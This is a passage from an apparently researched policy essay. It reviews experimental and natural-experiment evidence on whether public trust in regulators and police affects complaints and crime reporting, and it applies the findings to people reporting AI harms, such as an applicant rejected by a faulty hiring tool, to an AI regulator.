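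*Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, by Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, tested whether people trust regulators more when they explain their decisions. In the experiment, 1,546 Dutch adults read stories about the regulator of financial markets, schools or health care. In each story, the regulator gave an offender a second chance and punished it a year later. Some people read only the decision, while others also read how the regulator had reached it, why, or both. A control group read a general description of the regulator.

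Any information about the decision raised trust, though differences between the groups accounted for only about 2% of the variation. The increase was clear for the education and health regulators but not for the financial one. Some participants read that the regulator had imposed the punishment to protect vulnerable customers, clients or pupils, which is a plain statement of values. On average, they trusted the regulator no more than people who read the other accounts. This explanation increased trust only in the education regulator. Stating good values seems to add little once people know the regulator has acted.

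Openness does not always increase trust. Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020) ran two survey experiments whose results went against their expectations. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, they called for a more critical look at the belief that openness builds trust.

Words did more when the regulator itself had failed. Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025), in *Damage control*, gave 1,568 Danes news stories in which lax regulation had let people come to harm: pesticide on broccoli poisoned them, hackers took their data from a hospital's unsecured server, or a bank overcharged them. In some versions the regulator declined to comment. In others it admitted the problem, adding that it had met acceptable standards or had lacked resources, or it took responsibility and either apologised or said that it had assigned more staff. In the control version nobody asked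 it for a comment. A separate story concerned a financial regulator that had been too strict. Average trust, again out of seven, came out as follows:

| Regulator and failure | Nobody asked | Declined to comment | Admitted the problem | Took responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, too lax | 3.92 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 4.03 |
| Data protection, too lax | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Finance, too lax | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.64 | 3.58 |
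| Finance, too strict | 3.41 | 3.32 | 3.35 | 3.59 |

In all three cases of lax regulation, a regulator that took responsibility scored about half a point higher than one that declined to comment. That difference is more than three times the effect of a fine in the six-country experiment. Compared with the control version, taking responsibility made a reliable difference only for the data protection regulator. When the regulator had been too strict, nothing it said made a reliable difference.

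For the food and data protection regulators, the response changed how much people thought the agency cared about the public and how honest they thought it was, but not how competent they thought it was, even though one of the responses was a promise of more staff. A regulator could presumably get the same half-point gain from a well-written press release without hiring anyone.

### Staff who resemble the public

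People can see who works at an agency more easily than they can see its values. According to the theory of symbolic representation, a group trusts an agency more when its staff resemble the group, even if the staff do nothing differently. In 2014 Norma Riccucci, Gregg Van Ryzin and Cecilia Lavena asked 962 people to judge an imaginary police unit that handled domestic violence. Riccucci and Van Ryzin write that they varied both the unit's performance and its mix of men and women. According to the UNC School of Government's *Representative Bureaucracy and Legitimacy in Policing*, participants rated the units with a better gender balance as fairer and more trustworthy.

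In a later experiment on cooperation, women said they were more willing to recycle when an imaginary recycling authority employed more women. Recycling takes some effort, as making a complaint does, so willingness to recycle is closer to willingness to complain than a rating of trust is, although the women only had to say they would recycle.

*Representative bureaucracy and its symbolic effect on citizens* (Van Ryzin, Riccucci and Li, 2017) repeated the method with a similar sample, but for an agency that prepares for emergencies, and found no effect of gender. Gender might matter where the harm falls mainly on women, as with domestic violence, but that hardly explains the effect found for recycling. Two positive results and one null are weak grounds for expecting a regulator to receive more reports of sexual deepfakes just because it employs more women, even though most of the people in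 such images are women.

Race may work differently, because some people fear the authority itself. In an experiment in early 2022, Black Americans compared profiles of police officers and were less afraid of non-White officers and of women. In the reporting rule, that would reduce the perceived risk (r) rather than make action seem more likely (p). Riccucci, Van Ryzin and Jackson (2018), in *Representative Bureaucracy, Race, and Policing*, varied the share of Black officers in a police force and asked Black and white respondents to judge the force on civilian complaints of police misconduct. This experiment dealt more directly with complaints, but it still measured opinions of the force among people who had no complaint of their own to make.

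### Experiments on AI

In the largest recent experiment on AI regulation, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Participants saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one proposal from each pair. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The study used a conjoint design, which varies these features at random so that the effect of each can be measured separately.

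People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those that put innovation first. This gap was about four times as large as the gap on either of the other features. It was widest in the UK, Germany and the US, and in China it was too small to rule out chance. For AI at work, people had no clear preference between government and technology firms, so workers may not see a public regulator as being on their side.

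If people trust institutions that share their aims, a regulator that announces a shift from safety to innovation should lose more trust than it gains. Lundgren and Tallberg did not test this. They asked respondents which proposal they preferred, not whether they would trust the body that ran it or take a complaint to it. A person can prefer a safety-first rule while doubting that anyone will enforce it. Trust in government was also unrelated to whether people wanted AI regulated at all.

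Another experiment concerned AI that a public authority uses itself. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) found that explaining an algorithm's recommendations increased people's trust and their trust-related behaviour, whatever form the explanation took. They suggest that people may respond to the effort of explaining rather than to the explanation's content. This fits the Dutch result, where giving the reason for a punishment had little effect beyond that of announcing it.

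No published experiment appears to have varied who controls an AI regulator, or how independent it is from government, and then measured trust in the regulator. None of the experiments described above measured whether anyone reported a harm.

### From a survey answer to a complaint

Most of these studies therefore bear on whether perceived values affect trust, and some address only related questions, such as whether a fine raises trust. A few also measured behaviour, with mixed results. Students relied more on a like-minded adviser when they gave up nothing by doing so, and Democrats who had read about Trump's EPA gave a few cents more to a group that opposed the spraying. But those Democrats did not change how much they valued orange juice. Filing a complaint also takes more effort than making a guess or giving a few cents.

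The participants also had an easier task than Ruth, because the researchers told them that a regulator existed, what it did and that somebody had broken the rules. Ruth would have to find all of that out herself. A story read in a minute may exaggerate the influence of values by describing them to people who would otherwise never think about the regulator. Or it may understate their influence, because a reputation for siding with business builds up over years and one paragraph can't undo it.

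Measuring complaints directly would take a much bigger study, because so few people complain. If 1.4% of harmed people go to an agency, as in the survey of American workers by Weil, Costa and Schneider, a trial would need about 5,500 harmed people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.1%. Burnitt and colleagues recruited about 5,500 people in total, and did not need any of them to have suffered harm.

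The researchers would also have to avoid lying to victims about a body that might help them. The EPA experiment suggests a way to do this, because two opposed administrations had defended the same policy. If an AI regulator kept its complaints procedure after a change of government, researchers could send rejected job applicants the same accurate description of how to complain. Half the letters would name the government that introduced the procedure and half the one that kept it, and the regulator could count the complaints from each group.

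## Surveys and trials on police legitimacy and crime reporting

Most evidence on whether trust in an authority leads people to report to it comes from research on the police. Like regulators that rely on complaints, the police learn of many problems only when someone reports them. Most researchers have asked people what they would do if they saw a crime. A few have changed how officers behave and looked for effects on the public, and very few have recorded whether people later called the police.

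### What New Yorkers said they would do

Sunshine and Tyler (2003), in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, surveyed New York City twice. In spring and summer 2001, they mailed questionnaires to registered voters and received 586 replies (a 22% response rate). In summer 2002, after the attack on the World Trade Center, interviewers reached 1,653 residents by telephone (a 64% response rate).

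Both surveys measured legitimacy with nineteen questions, such as whether people should accept police decisions they think are wrong. The researchers compared it with three other beliefs: how well the police fight crime and help people who call, how likely respondents were to be punished if they broke the law, and how fairly the police serve different groups. The outcome was how likely people said they were to cooperate with the police. The 2001 survey covered ten activities, from reporting a crime to sitting on a neighbourhood committee, while the 2002 survey covered only three, all closely related to reporting crime.

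| Belief about the police | Link to stated cooperation, 2001 | Link to stated cooperation, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Police performance | 0.11 | None found |
| Risk of punishment | None found | 0.16 |
| Fair service to all groups | None found | None found |
| Variation that all the factors explain together | 14% | 16% |

The first four rows show how much cooperation changes, in standard deviations, when one belief rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. In 2001, a person about one point higher on the six-point legitimacy scale was just over a quarter of a point higher on the six-point cooperation scale. Of the four beliefs, legitimacy had the strongest link to cooperation in both years, but most of the differences in cooperation between people were unrelated to any of them.

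The comparison is also less fair to the instrumental account than it looks, because neither survey asked what people thought they might lose by reporting, such as a neighbour's goodwill or their own safety. Those possible losses make up the whole right-hand side of the rule for when Ruth will complain. The risk that Sunshine and Tyler measured was the risk of respondents being punished for their own offences.

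The legitimacy scale is also broad. In 2001 it included pride in the police department, anger at it, and agreement with "many of the values that define what the NYPD stands for". In 2002 people also said whether the law represents the values of the powerful rather than those of people like themselves. Because the scale combines perceived values with confidence in the department's competence and a sense of duty, the surveys cannot show how much of the link to cooperation comes from values.

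The overlap also matters for the other main finding, that people who thought the police were fair also thought them legitimate. In 2001, fairness predicted legitimacy about three times as strongly as performance did. But the researchers counted trust in police motives as part of fair treatment, and in 2002 the legitimacy scale also included a question about whether the police care about everyone's well-being. Part of the correlation between fairness and legitimacy could come from using similar questions to measure both.

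The relationship between legitimacy and support for the police, which included cooperating, obeying the law and backing police powers, was similar for white, Black and Hispanic New Yorkers. A later article, *Rebuilding trust between police communities through procedural justice reconciliation* (2020), added a question closer to Ruth's by asking whether people would take a grievance to the police instead of seeking revenge. Legitimacy was again the strongest influence among those compared. All of these answers, though, are about what people say they would do, and they may not follow through.

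### What the pooled studies add

Across 152 samples, the correlation between seeing the police as fair and seeing them as legitimate is about 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It tends to be stronger in younger samples and in more developed countries. It doesn't vary reliably with the share of women or ethnic minorities in a sample, although comparing whole samples could miss differences between people within them.

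People who identify more strongly with their nation, their community or the police also tend to see the police as more legitimate. The correlation was about 0.55 for identification with the police themselves, higher than for identification with a nation or community. If identifying with the police partly means thinking that they are on one's side, this is evidence about the link between perceived values and trust. People seem less likely to identify with the staff of a data protection office.

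The correlations shrink as the outcome gets closer to reporting. Bolger and Walters (2019), in *The relationship between police procedural justice, police legitimacy, and people's willingness*, pooled 56 studies of whether people would help the police. The overall correlation between perceived fairness and willingness to cooperate was 0.20, so differences in one account for about 4% of the differences in the other. Only two of the studies followed people over time.

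The evidence on obeying the law weakens in a similar way. Across 64 pooled studies, perceived fairness and legitimacy were both associated with compliance. In the studies that followed people over time, fairness still predicted legitimacy and legitimacy still predicted compliance, but fairness had no reliable effect on compliance beyond any it had through legitimacy.

Those are reviews of opinions. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Legitimacy in Policing*, reviewed attempts to change them. They included programmes that set out to raise legitimacy or that used at least one element of procedural justice, such as giving people a say, and they pooled 41 evaluations from 30 documents. They reported the results as odds ratios, where 1 means that a programme made no difference:

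- **Perceived fairness:** 1.47, with a likely range of 1.16 to 1.86.
- **Compliance and cooperation:** 1.62, with a likely range of 1.13 to 2.32.
- **Legitimacy:** 1.58, with a likely range of 0.85 to 2.95, so the programmes may have had no effect on it.

An odds ratio of 1.62 would raise a 50% chance of cooperating to about 62%, a large gain for any regulator. But the figure covers cooperation and compliance together, because only two studies measured cooperation. Many of the programmes also combined several community policing measures, including foot patrols and local grants, so people may have responded to seeing more of the police. Only four of the 30 documents described randomised trials.

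Three documents evaluated new ways of handling complaints against the police, including one designed around procedural justice. Complaint handling is closer to the ICO's work than foot patrols are. The journal version of the review, *Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* (2013), found that the programmes as a whole raised satisfaction with and confidence in the police. Complainants who are satisfied with how an office treated them may be more willing to accept what it offers, but the review did not test that.

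### Training officers to be fair

The best test of whether fair treatment by police changes public opinion is to train randomly chosen officers to be fairer and then survey the public. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues ran such a test in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston, reported in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022). They matched 28 patrol officers in pairs by background and experience and randomly picked one from each pair for five days of procedural justice training, which included role play. The others had half a day on patrol tactics and data collection. In each city, the researchers chose 40 high-crime streets and assigned half to officers with the procedural justice training and half to officers without it. The trial ran for nine months in each city.

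The training changed officers' behavior. Observers rode with officers for 129 shifts, without knowing who had taken the course, and coded 508 interactions with the public. Trained officers scored higher on voice, neutrality and respect, while untrained officers' average disrespect score was about seven times as high. Trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests.

Recorded crime fell by 14% on the trained officers' streets relative to the other streets during the trial. Arrests generate crime records, so fewer arrests could explain some of that fall, though the fall was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests anyway. The difference in the six months after the trial was smaller and could be due to chance.

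Residents' views changed less. Interviewers surveyed them door to door before and after the trial, except in Houston, where the pandemic forced the second round to be done by telephone. On streets with trained officers, residents became less likely than those elsewhere to say that the police harassed people or used too much force. But their views of police fairness and legitimacy did not reliably improve. The estimated effects on legitimacy were tiny, and the one for the residents' own street was slightly negative.

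This result counts against the idea that fairer officers make a police force more legitimate, and Weisburd and colleagues say so. The test is not decisive, because trained officers provided only about half to three fifths of the police time on their streets, so residents also kept meeting untrained officers. The trial could also have missed an effect about half the size of the smallest one it was designed to detect.

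The trial's closest measure of crime reporting was the number of calls from the public. Calls fell by about 9% on the trained officers' streets relative to the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a reliable fall would be hard to interpret, because residents might have had less crime to report or been less willing to report it. A regulator that received fewer complaints after improving its service would have the same difficulty interpreting the drop.

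Trials of shorter encounters have had mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, a single encounter in which officers followed procedural justice principles improved people's opinions of the encounter, and through that their views of the police and willingness to cooperate. Kuen (2024), in *Reassessing the process-based model*, describes two challenges to this finding. Thompson and Pickett objected that the researchers had randomised the encounter but not people's perception of its fairness, so the links from that perception to views of the police and willingness to cooperate were still correlations. A replication by MacQueen and Bradford, with a similar design, found no significant effect on legitimacy.

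The experimental evidence most favourable to a role for values is in Posch's thesis, *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, which combines a Scottish trial with experiments on online volunteers from the US and the UK. In the online experiments, duty to obey affected compliance with the law, while the belief that the police share one's values affected willingness to cooperate. Again, this was a measure of willingness, not of actual cooperation. If the finding holds for regulators, Ruth's sense that the ICO shares her purposes should matter more for whether she complains than her sense that she ought to obey it. Posch also found that fair treatment raised legitimacy by giving people a greater sense of power, not by strengthening their identification with a group. That goes against Tyler's explanation but suits the ICO better, because a caseworker could give Ruth some control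 over her complaint without making her feel part of a group.

### Which way the influence runs

There are at least three possible reasons why people who think the police are fair also think they are legitimate and say they would help them. Fair treatment may produce legitimacy, and legitimacy may produce help, as Tyler holds. The influence may also run in the other direction. Someone who already respects the police may see a brisk officer as efficient, while others see the same officer as a bully. Someone who reported a burglary and got her things back may also think better of the police afterwards. Or something else, such as a trusting temperament or a comfortable neighbourhood, may lead people to see the police as fair and legitimate and to be willing to help them.

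A survey that questions each person only once cannot establish the order of causes. Sunshine and Tyler acknowledged this in 2003 and wrote that testing the order would ultimately take experiments. By 2017, police forces were already training officers based on procedural justice theory. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep objected that it was premature to apply the theory to policing without more definitive studies of cause and effect. *Recent publications on procedural fairness summer 2017* (2017), a list of new research, summarizes the exchange.

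Tyler thought the principles were ready to use, and the theory does have support beyond police surveys. Sunshine and Tyler had pointed to supporting research on courts, mediation, workplaces and prisons, and to an earlier study by Tyler that followed people over time. *Recent publications on procedural fairness winter 2017* (2017) summarises another 2017 article, in which Tyler argued that lawmakers should draw on social science theory as well as evaluations of existing policies. Police chiefs also have to train recruits in the meantime, and waiting for a perfect trial means continuing to use methods that may have no better evidence behind them.

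That is a reasonable defence of the training, but it doesn't make the estimates any more certain. Two years later Tyler and Tracey Meares themselves wrote that no single policing study had tested the whole chain from fair treatment through legitimacy to behaviour. In a 2020 update, *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep again reached a similar conclusion about the effect of fair treatment on crime. They also argued that fair treatment is worthwhile whether or not it reduces crime, and regulators could make the same argument for answering complaints politely.

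Part of the dispute is about crime rather than reporting, but the doubt about causes applies to both, and newer research has tended to strengthen it. *Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* (Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith, 2020) examined whether perceived fairness comes before legitimacy and whether stable differences between people explain both. Kuen cites this work in arguing that one-off surveys probably overstate the relationship between fairness and legitimacy. *The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* used three rounds of interviews with 617 people in Baltimore. It found that seeing the police as fair did little to predict a later sense of duty to obey, and it found some evidence that duty predicted later views of fairness.

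*Declining Trends in Crime Reporting and Victims' Trust of Police* (Xie, Ortiz Solis and Chauhan, 2024) found that both reporting and trust fell over two decades in the United States. Falling trust may have reduced reporting, but both could have fallen for some other reason.

### Who called the police in Baltimore

Outside the studies of emergency calls and of immigrants' reporting, researchers have rarely checked what people went on to do. Kuen did, using interviews with the same 617 Baltimore residents in 2013–14, 2015 and 2017–18. Most lived on streets with a lot of violent or drug crime. In the last round, 34.5% said they had called the police in the past year about a problem in their home or neighbourhood. Kuen tested whether their earlier opinions predicted these calls, controlling for whether they had called before the first round, fear of crime, age, race, past victimisation and type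 of street.

Seeing the police as fair in 2013–14 made no difference. One of the three questions on fairness asked whether the police "care about your problems on your block", which comes close to measuring trust in their motives. In a further check, trust in the police had no reliable effect either, though answers on trust were hard to distinguish from answers on fairness.

A stronger sense of duty to obey did raise the odds of a later call. Each extra point on its four-point scale in 2015 raised them by about 73%, but few people differed by a whole point. A more typical difference of one standard deviation raised the odds by about 24%, which would raise a 34.5% chance of calling to just under 40%.

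Two of the three questions on duty were about the law in general, such as whether people should obey it when it goes against what they think is right. Law-abiding people may call the police more, whatever they think of the officers. Kuen repeated the analysis with the one question that mentioned the police and got consistent results, which makes this explanation less likely. The survey had no question about whether people shared the police's values, so it cannot confirm or contradict Posch.

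Practical need mattered at least as much as duty. A one standard deviation increase in fear of crime raised the odds of calling the police by about 43%. People who had called before the first interview had about three times the odds of calling later. Kuen thinks this could reflect people's dispositions, or needs that persist from year to year.

The null result on fairness has limits. The first and last rounds were about three and a half years apart, and opinions of the police could change a good deal in that time. In April 2015, during the second round, Freddie Gray, a Black man, died after being injured in Baltimore police custody, though Kuen doubts that this changed the findings. The 617 were the people interviewers managed to find three times, and they had lived on their street for an average of 16 years. Kuen knew who had called but not how many problems each person had had, so the study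 does not give a reporting rate.

### From the police to an AI regulator

Some of these findings should carry over to AI regulators. People who see a regulator as legitimate will probably say they would help it, as they do with the police, but their answers will probably overstate what they do. There is little reason to expect habits or practical needs to matter less for AI harms than for crime. A victim of a sexual deepfake who needs the image removed quickly is in a similar position to a resident who fears a break-in. In countries where making or sharing such images is a crime, she may go to the police, and then the findings about police apply directly.

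Ruth's case is different, mainly because she may not know that she has anything to report. Sunshine and Tyler asked people to imagine a crime in front of them, and Kuen asked about problems that residents had noticed. Trust can only affect reporting among people who know about the harm. If a faulty hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people, 100 of them find out, and 10% of those complain, the regulator gets 10 complaints. If greater legitimacy raised the complaint rate by five percentage points, about the size of the effect in Baltimore, the regulator would get 15. If instead the company had to tell another 100 people about the error, and they trusted the regulator no more than the first 100 did, it would get 20.

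People who know they were harmed may still not report it. Fraud is probably a closer parallel to AI harm than street crime is, because it often happens online and the victim may never see who did it. *Reporting fraud victimization to the police* found that victims went to the police in only 11.8% of 608 fraud cases. Few of the characteristics that the researchers tested, which included trust in the police, consistently predicted who reported.

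People also meet the police far more often than a regulator, so opinions of the ICO must come mostly from the news or from feelings about the government. Training its caseworkers would not change the views of people who have never contacted it. In the three American cities, even months of patrols by well-trained officers did not reliably change residents' views of police legitimacy.

Fair treatment could matter more once somebody has complained. Jansen, Ruiter and van Steden (2024), in *Crime reporting and victim satisfaction with the police*, studied 25,760 crime victims in the Netherlands and found that how the police acted during and after a report mattered for victims' satisfaction. They suggest that fairly simple measures might raise satisfaction, but they have not tested this. For the ICO, a similar measure might be telling Ruth that her complaint has arrived and what will happen to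 it, though that would not bring in people who never complained.

Duty to obey was the strongest predictor among opinions of authority in Baltimore, but it may not transfer well to the ICO. Police can stop and arrest the person they are talking to, and *The limits of procedural justice* treats this coercive power as fundamental to their work. The ICO has powers over the company that rejected Ruth but gives her no orders, so it is unclear what a duty to obey the ICO would mean to her. Shared purposes make more sense as a reason for her to help the ICO, but Kuen could not test them.

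A regulator can also try to increase reporting without first changing what people think of the regulator. Kuen describes an experiment in Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, in which officers looked for local leaders and influential residents willing to work with them, and used these contacts to encourage reporting. Residents reported more crimes and other problems. Unions and advice charities might similarly encourage people to report AI harms, particularly in the EU, where a charity can complain under the AI Act in its own name. Ruth might tell her union about the rejection even if she would never write to the ICO.

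## Natural experiments on how people responded when an authority changed

Surveys seldom follow people for long enough to see what they do after they change their minds about an authority. A natural experiment, which uses an outside event or policy change in place of random assignment, sometimes makes this possible. Researchers can compare behaviour before and after the event, which usually matters more to some people than to others. The events researchers have studied this way involved the police, immigration officers and the president, and none involved an AI regulator. Researchers looked for the public's response in emergency calls, safety complaints, insurance purchases and tax returns.

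### Emergency calls in Milwaukee

In October 2004 a group of men, several of them off-duty police officers, beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, outside a party in Milwaukee after accusing him of stealing a police badge. Most of the city heard about it only on 6 February 2005, when the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel printed a photograph of his swollen face on its front page.

*Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) used records of every emergency call in the city to track weekly calls about crime in 596 neighbourhoods. The study extended the trend from before the story into the following year, fitted a curve to the actual calls, and counted the gap between the two as lost calls. It estimated that about 22,200 calls were lost, roughly one in six of those expected, while about 110,000 were made. Black neighbourhoods accounted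 for 56% of the loss, and calls there stayed low for more than a year. In white neighbourhoods the drop was small and brief.

Two checks supported the link to the story. Calls about car accidents, which have little to do with trust in the police, went up. Calls about crime in Black neighbourhoods did not change in the weeks between the beating and the newspaper's report of it. Calls about crime also fell in Milwaukee after news of another local beating and after police in New York killed Sean Bell, but they rose after a transit officer in California killed Oscar Grant.

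They had good reason to look at calls instead of opinions. In a survey they cite, 93% of Black respondents and 90% of white respondents said they would call the police about a burglary, but only 35% of Black respondents expected the police to take them seriously, compared with 60% of white respondents. Anyone who measured only intentions would have concluded that this difference in trust had no consequences.

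*Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (Zoorob 2020) reanalysed the data and found that the result depended on one unusual week, the 47th after the story and the last in the series. An extreme value at the end of a series can bend the whole fitted curve, and the lost calls are the area between that curve and the projected trend. Without that week, the story had no statistically significant effect on total calls or on calls about violence. Estimates from methods that rely less on distant weeks also showed no fall in Black neighbourhoods, white neighbourhoods or the city as a whole. A simple plot showed calls holding steady around the date of the story.

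Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020), in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, agreed that the week needed scrutiny and dropped it from their analysis. But they argued it was suspicious that calls had stayed steady. The story broke in February, when crime is at its lowest, and as the weather warmed the police recorded more crime while calls hardly rose. After they adjusted for each week's temperature, the decline reappeared, though calls returned to the expected level within a few months.

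The evidence in the reply still supports a drop in calls, but a much smaller one. A drop lasting a few months would mean far fewer lost calls than one lasting more than a year, so the estimate of 22,200 is probably much too high. Controlling for temperature is sensible, but the researchers added that control after a critic had shown that the original result was fragile, which makes the new result less convincing than if they had planned the analysis in advance.

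Strom and Wire (2024), in *The impact of police violence on communities*, later repeated the design in another city after the police killed someone there, and again found that residents of majority-Black neighbourhoods made fewer calls. Officers also did much less on their own initiative in those neighbourhoods and slightly more in white ones. Residents may therefore have called less because they had lost trust, or because they saw fewer officers around and expected less help. In the reporting rule, lost trust could be an aversion to the police, and expecting less help could be a lower chance of useful action.

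### Why a count of reports misleads

The number of reports can stay steady or rise even as the reporting rate falls. Suppose a scandal damages the reputation of a regulator that takes reports of sexual deepfakes. If deepfakes become more common, the regulator could receive as many reports as before even though a smaller share of incidents is reported.

| Situation | Deepfakes | Reporting rate | Reports received |
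|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Abuse rises and victims withdraw | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |
| Abuse rises and victims report as before | 1,500 | 30% | 450 |
| Abuse is steady and victims withdraw | 1,000 | 21% | 210 |
| Abuse falls and victims report as before | 700 | 30% | 210 |

If abuse rises while victims become less willing to report it, the regulator could receive 300 reports in both years and see nothing wrong, even though the number of silent victims has grown from 700 to 1,200. If reports drop to 210, the regulator can't tell whether abuse or trust has fallen. It needs a second measure of harm that doesn't depend on victims coming forward.

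A commentator at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, made this mistake in 2016 when disputing the Milwaukee study. The commentator pointed to Chicago, where calls about shots fired were up 41% on the year before, even though the city had released a video of an officer killing Laquan McDonald. But shootings were up by nearly 50%, so calls per shooting had fallen by about 6%.

### Calls per gunshot after George Floyd's murder

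Many American cities have microphones on buildings that detect and locate gunfire. Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2023), in *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence*, used them to count harm independently of reports. They divided the number of emergency calls to the police by the number of gunshots detected in the same neighbourhoods. Their data cover 12.1 million calls and 55,523 shots in 13 cities in 2020.

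Calls per gunshot seem to track opinions of the police better than calls per resident do. In the weeks before the pandemic, cities where more people disliked the police had fewer calls per gunshot, but calls per resident had almost no relationship with that dislike. This comparison covers only eleven cities, because two were too small to match with the opinion survey.

In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer, Derek Chauvin, murdered George Floyd, and millions of people saw the video. In the weeks that followed, detected gunshots more than doubled and emergency calls fell by nearly a quarter. The ratio of calls to gunshots dropped by over half and stayed low until the end of the year. It fell at least as much in mostly white neighbourhoods as in Black and Hispanic ones. A jury convicted Chauvin in April 2021, but there was little sign that the ratio recovered.

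The size of the fall in calls per shot is harder to accept than its direction, because most emergency calls have nothing to do with gunfire. There were about 151 calls for each detected shot, and only about one of them concerned shooting. Suppose there are 100 shots and 15,100 calls, 100 of them about gunfire. If gunfire doubles, people report each shot as they did before and nothing else changes, there will be 15,200 calls for 200 shots, or 76 per shot. The ratio falls by about half although nobody has become less willing to call. A blog post about an early version of the study, *Police violence reduces civilian cooperation and engagement with law enforcement*, made the related point that the fall in total calls must have come from calls about things other than gunfire, and asked which ones.

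The researchers ran checks that largely avoid this problem, and these imply smaller falls. Their figures imply that, over the 73 days after the murder, total calls per gunshot fell by about half and calls about gunfire per gunshot fell by about a fifth. Calls about gunfire rose for four weeks during the protests before they dropped, so the fall may have been larger later in the year. The researchers also measured total calls against gunshots plus automatic alarms, such as those in banks and homes, because alarms go off whether or not anyone trusts the police. By this measure, total calls fell by about a quarter.

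Victims' accounts suggest an even smaller effect. The researchers used the National Crime Victimization Survey, a large government survey that asks people about crimes against them and whether they told the police. After the murder, victims were 1.5 percentage points more likely to say that they had stayed silent mainly because of the police, up from an average of 8.4%. Silence for private reasons did not change. Victims in this survey report roughly a third of crimes, so 1.5 fewer reports per 100 crimes would be a drop of about 4%, far less than half.

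These victims distrusted the police for different reasons. The researchers grouped together people who thought the police would not consider the crime important, people who thought the police would be ineffective, and people who feared bias or harassment. The first reason is about motives, the second mostly about competence, and the third partly about danger. The 2023 abstract attributed the victims' silence to fear of harassment, but in the version published in 2025, Ang and colleagues attribute it to mistrust of the police. Mistrust fits the mixed answers better.

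How widely people hear about a killing may also matter. In the two cities with older data, the ratio fell sharply after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. It did not fall after the five police killings that drew the most internet searches in the year before Floyd's murder, but people searched for each of these far less than for Floyd or Brown. Police shootings may still have small local effects without national attention. Ang and colleagues report that Mikdash and Zaiour (2023), who estimated crime and crime reporting separately around police shootings, found that reports of gunshots fell by 1–2% in the affected Minneapolis neighbourhoods.

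A low-profile regulator might therefore lose few complaints after most scandals. The ICO has never had nearly as much public attention as the Minneapolis police had in 2020. It could still lose complaints after a scandal elsewhere in government, since people in New York and Oakland changed their behaviour after a murder in Minneapolis.

### Secure Communities and crime victims

In 2008 the US government began a programme called Secure Communities. Local jails already sent the FBI the fingerprints of people they booked. Under the programme, the prints also went to the Department of Homeland Security, which checked whether it could deport the person. The programme expanded county by county until January 2013, largely because of technical limits and a shortage of resources. Researchers can therefore compare Hispanic residents of counties that already had the programme with those of counties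 still waiting for it.

Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst (2024), in *Community Engagement and Public Safety*, used the same victim survey to measure crime and reporting separately. Before the programme, Hispanic victims reported 33% of crimes to the police. Afterwards the rate fell by 9.5 percentage points, or about 30%, while the share of Hispanic people who became victims each month rose by 16%. The number of crimes reported to the police did not change, and neither did the reporting rate among non-Hispanic victims.

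Crime rose and the reporting rate fell, as in the invented deepfake case, and earlier researchers who relied on police records had found no effect. But the estimates imply that the police should have received fewer reports. Before the programme, there were 330 reports for every 1,000 crimes. A 16% rise makes 1,160 crimes, and at the new reporting rate of 23.5% the police would hear of about 273 of them, a fall of 17%. Crime would have had to rise by about 40% to keep reports at 330. Sampling error probably explains much of the mismatch, because only victims can say whether they reported a crime, so the reporting estimate rests on far fewer answers than the crime estimate. The directions of the two changes are therefore more reliable than their exact sizes.

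Other estimates vary as well. Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst (2024) noted in a footnote to an earlier draft of *Immigration Enforcement and Public Safety* that two criminologists using a different method had found an 86% rise in violent crimes against Latinos. The effect on reporting may also have faded. A chart accompanying the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Increased Immigration Enforcement and the Public Safety of Hispanics* (2024), shows Hispanic and non-Hispanic reporting rates both close to 30% two years after the programme began.

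The newest version, *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, estimates that a 10% decline in reporting raises offending by 7.9%, compared with about 5% in the 2024 estimate. The new figure fits better with a flat number of reports, because a 10% lower reporting rate and 7.9% more crime together leave the police with only about 3% fewer reports. In July 2026 Jácome and colleagues publicly archived their data instructions and code, so other researchers can check the analysis.

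The researchers argue that the drop in reporting caused the extra crime by lowering offenders' risk of arrest. Groups of counties with larger declines in reporting also had larger increases in crime. The Hispanic share of people arrested fell, as one would expect if offenders with no fear of deportation took advantage of the drop in reporting. If companies respond in the same way, distrust of an AI regulator would lead to more harm as well as fewer reports of it. For example, a company that expected few rejected applicants to complain would have less reason to test its hiring software.

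### Complaints about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, relies heavily on complaints from workers. Grittner and Johnson (2021), in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, found that Secure Communities substantially reduced complaints to safety regulators and increased injuries at workplaces with Hispanic workers. They think the best explanation is that employers put less effort into safety once workers were less willing to complain.

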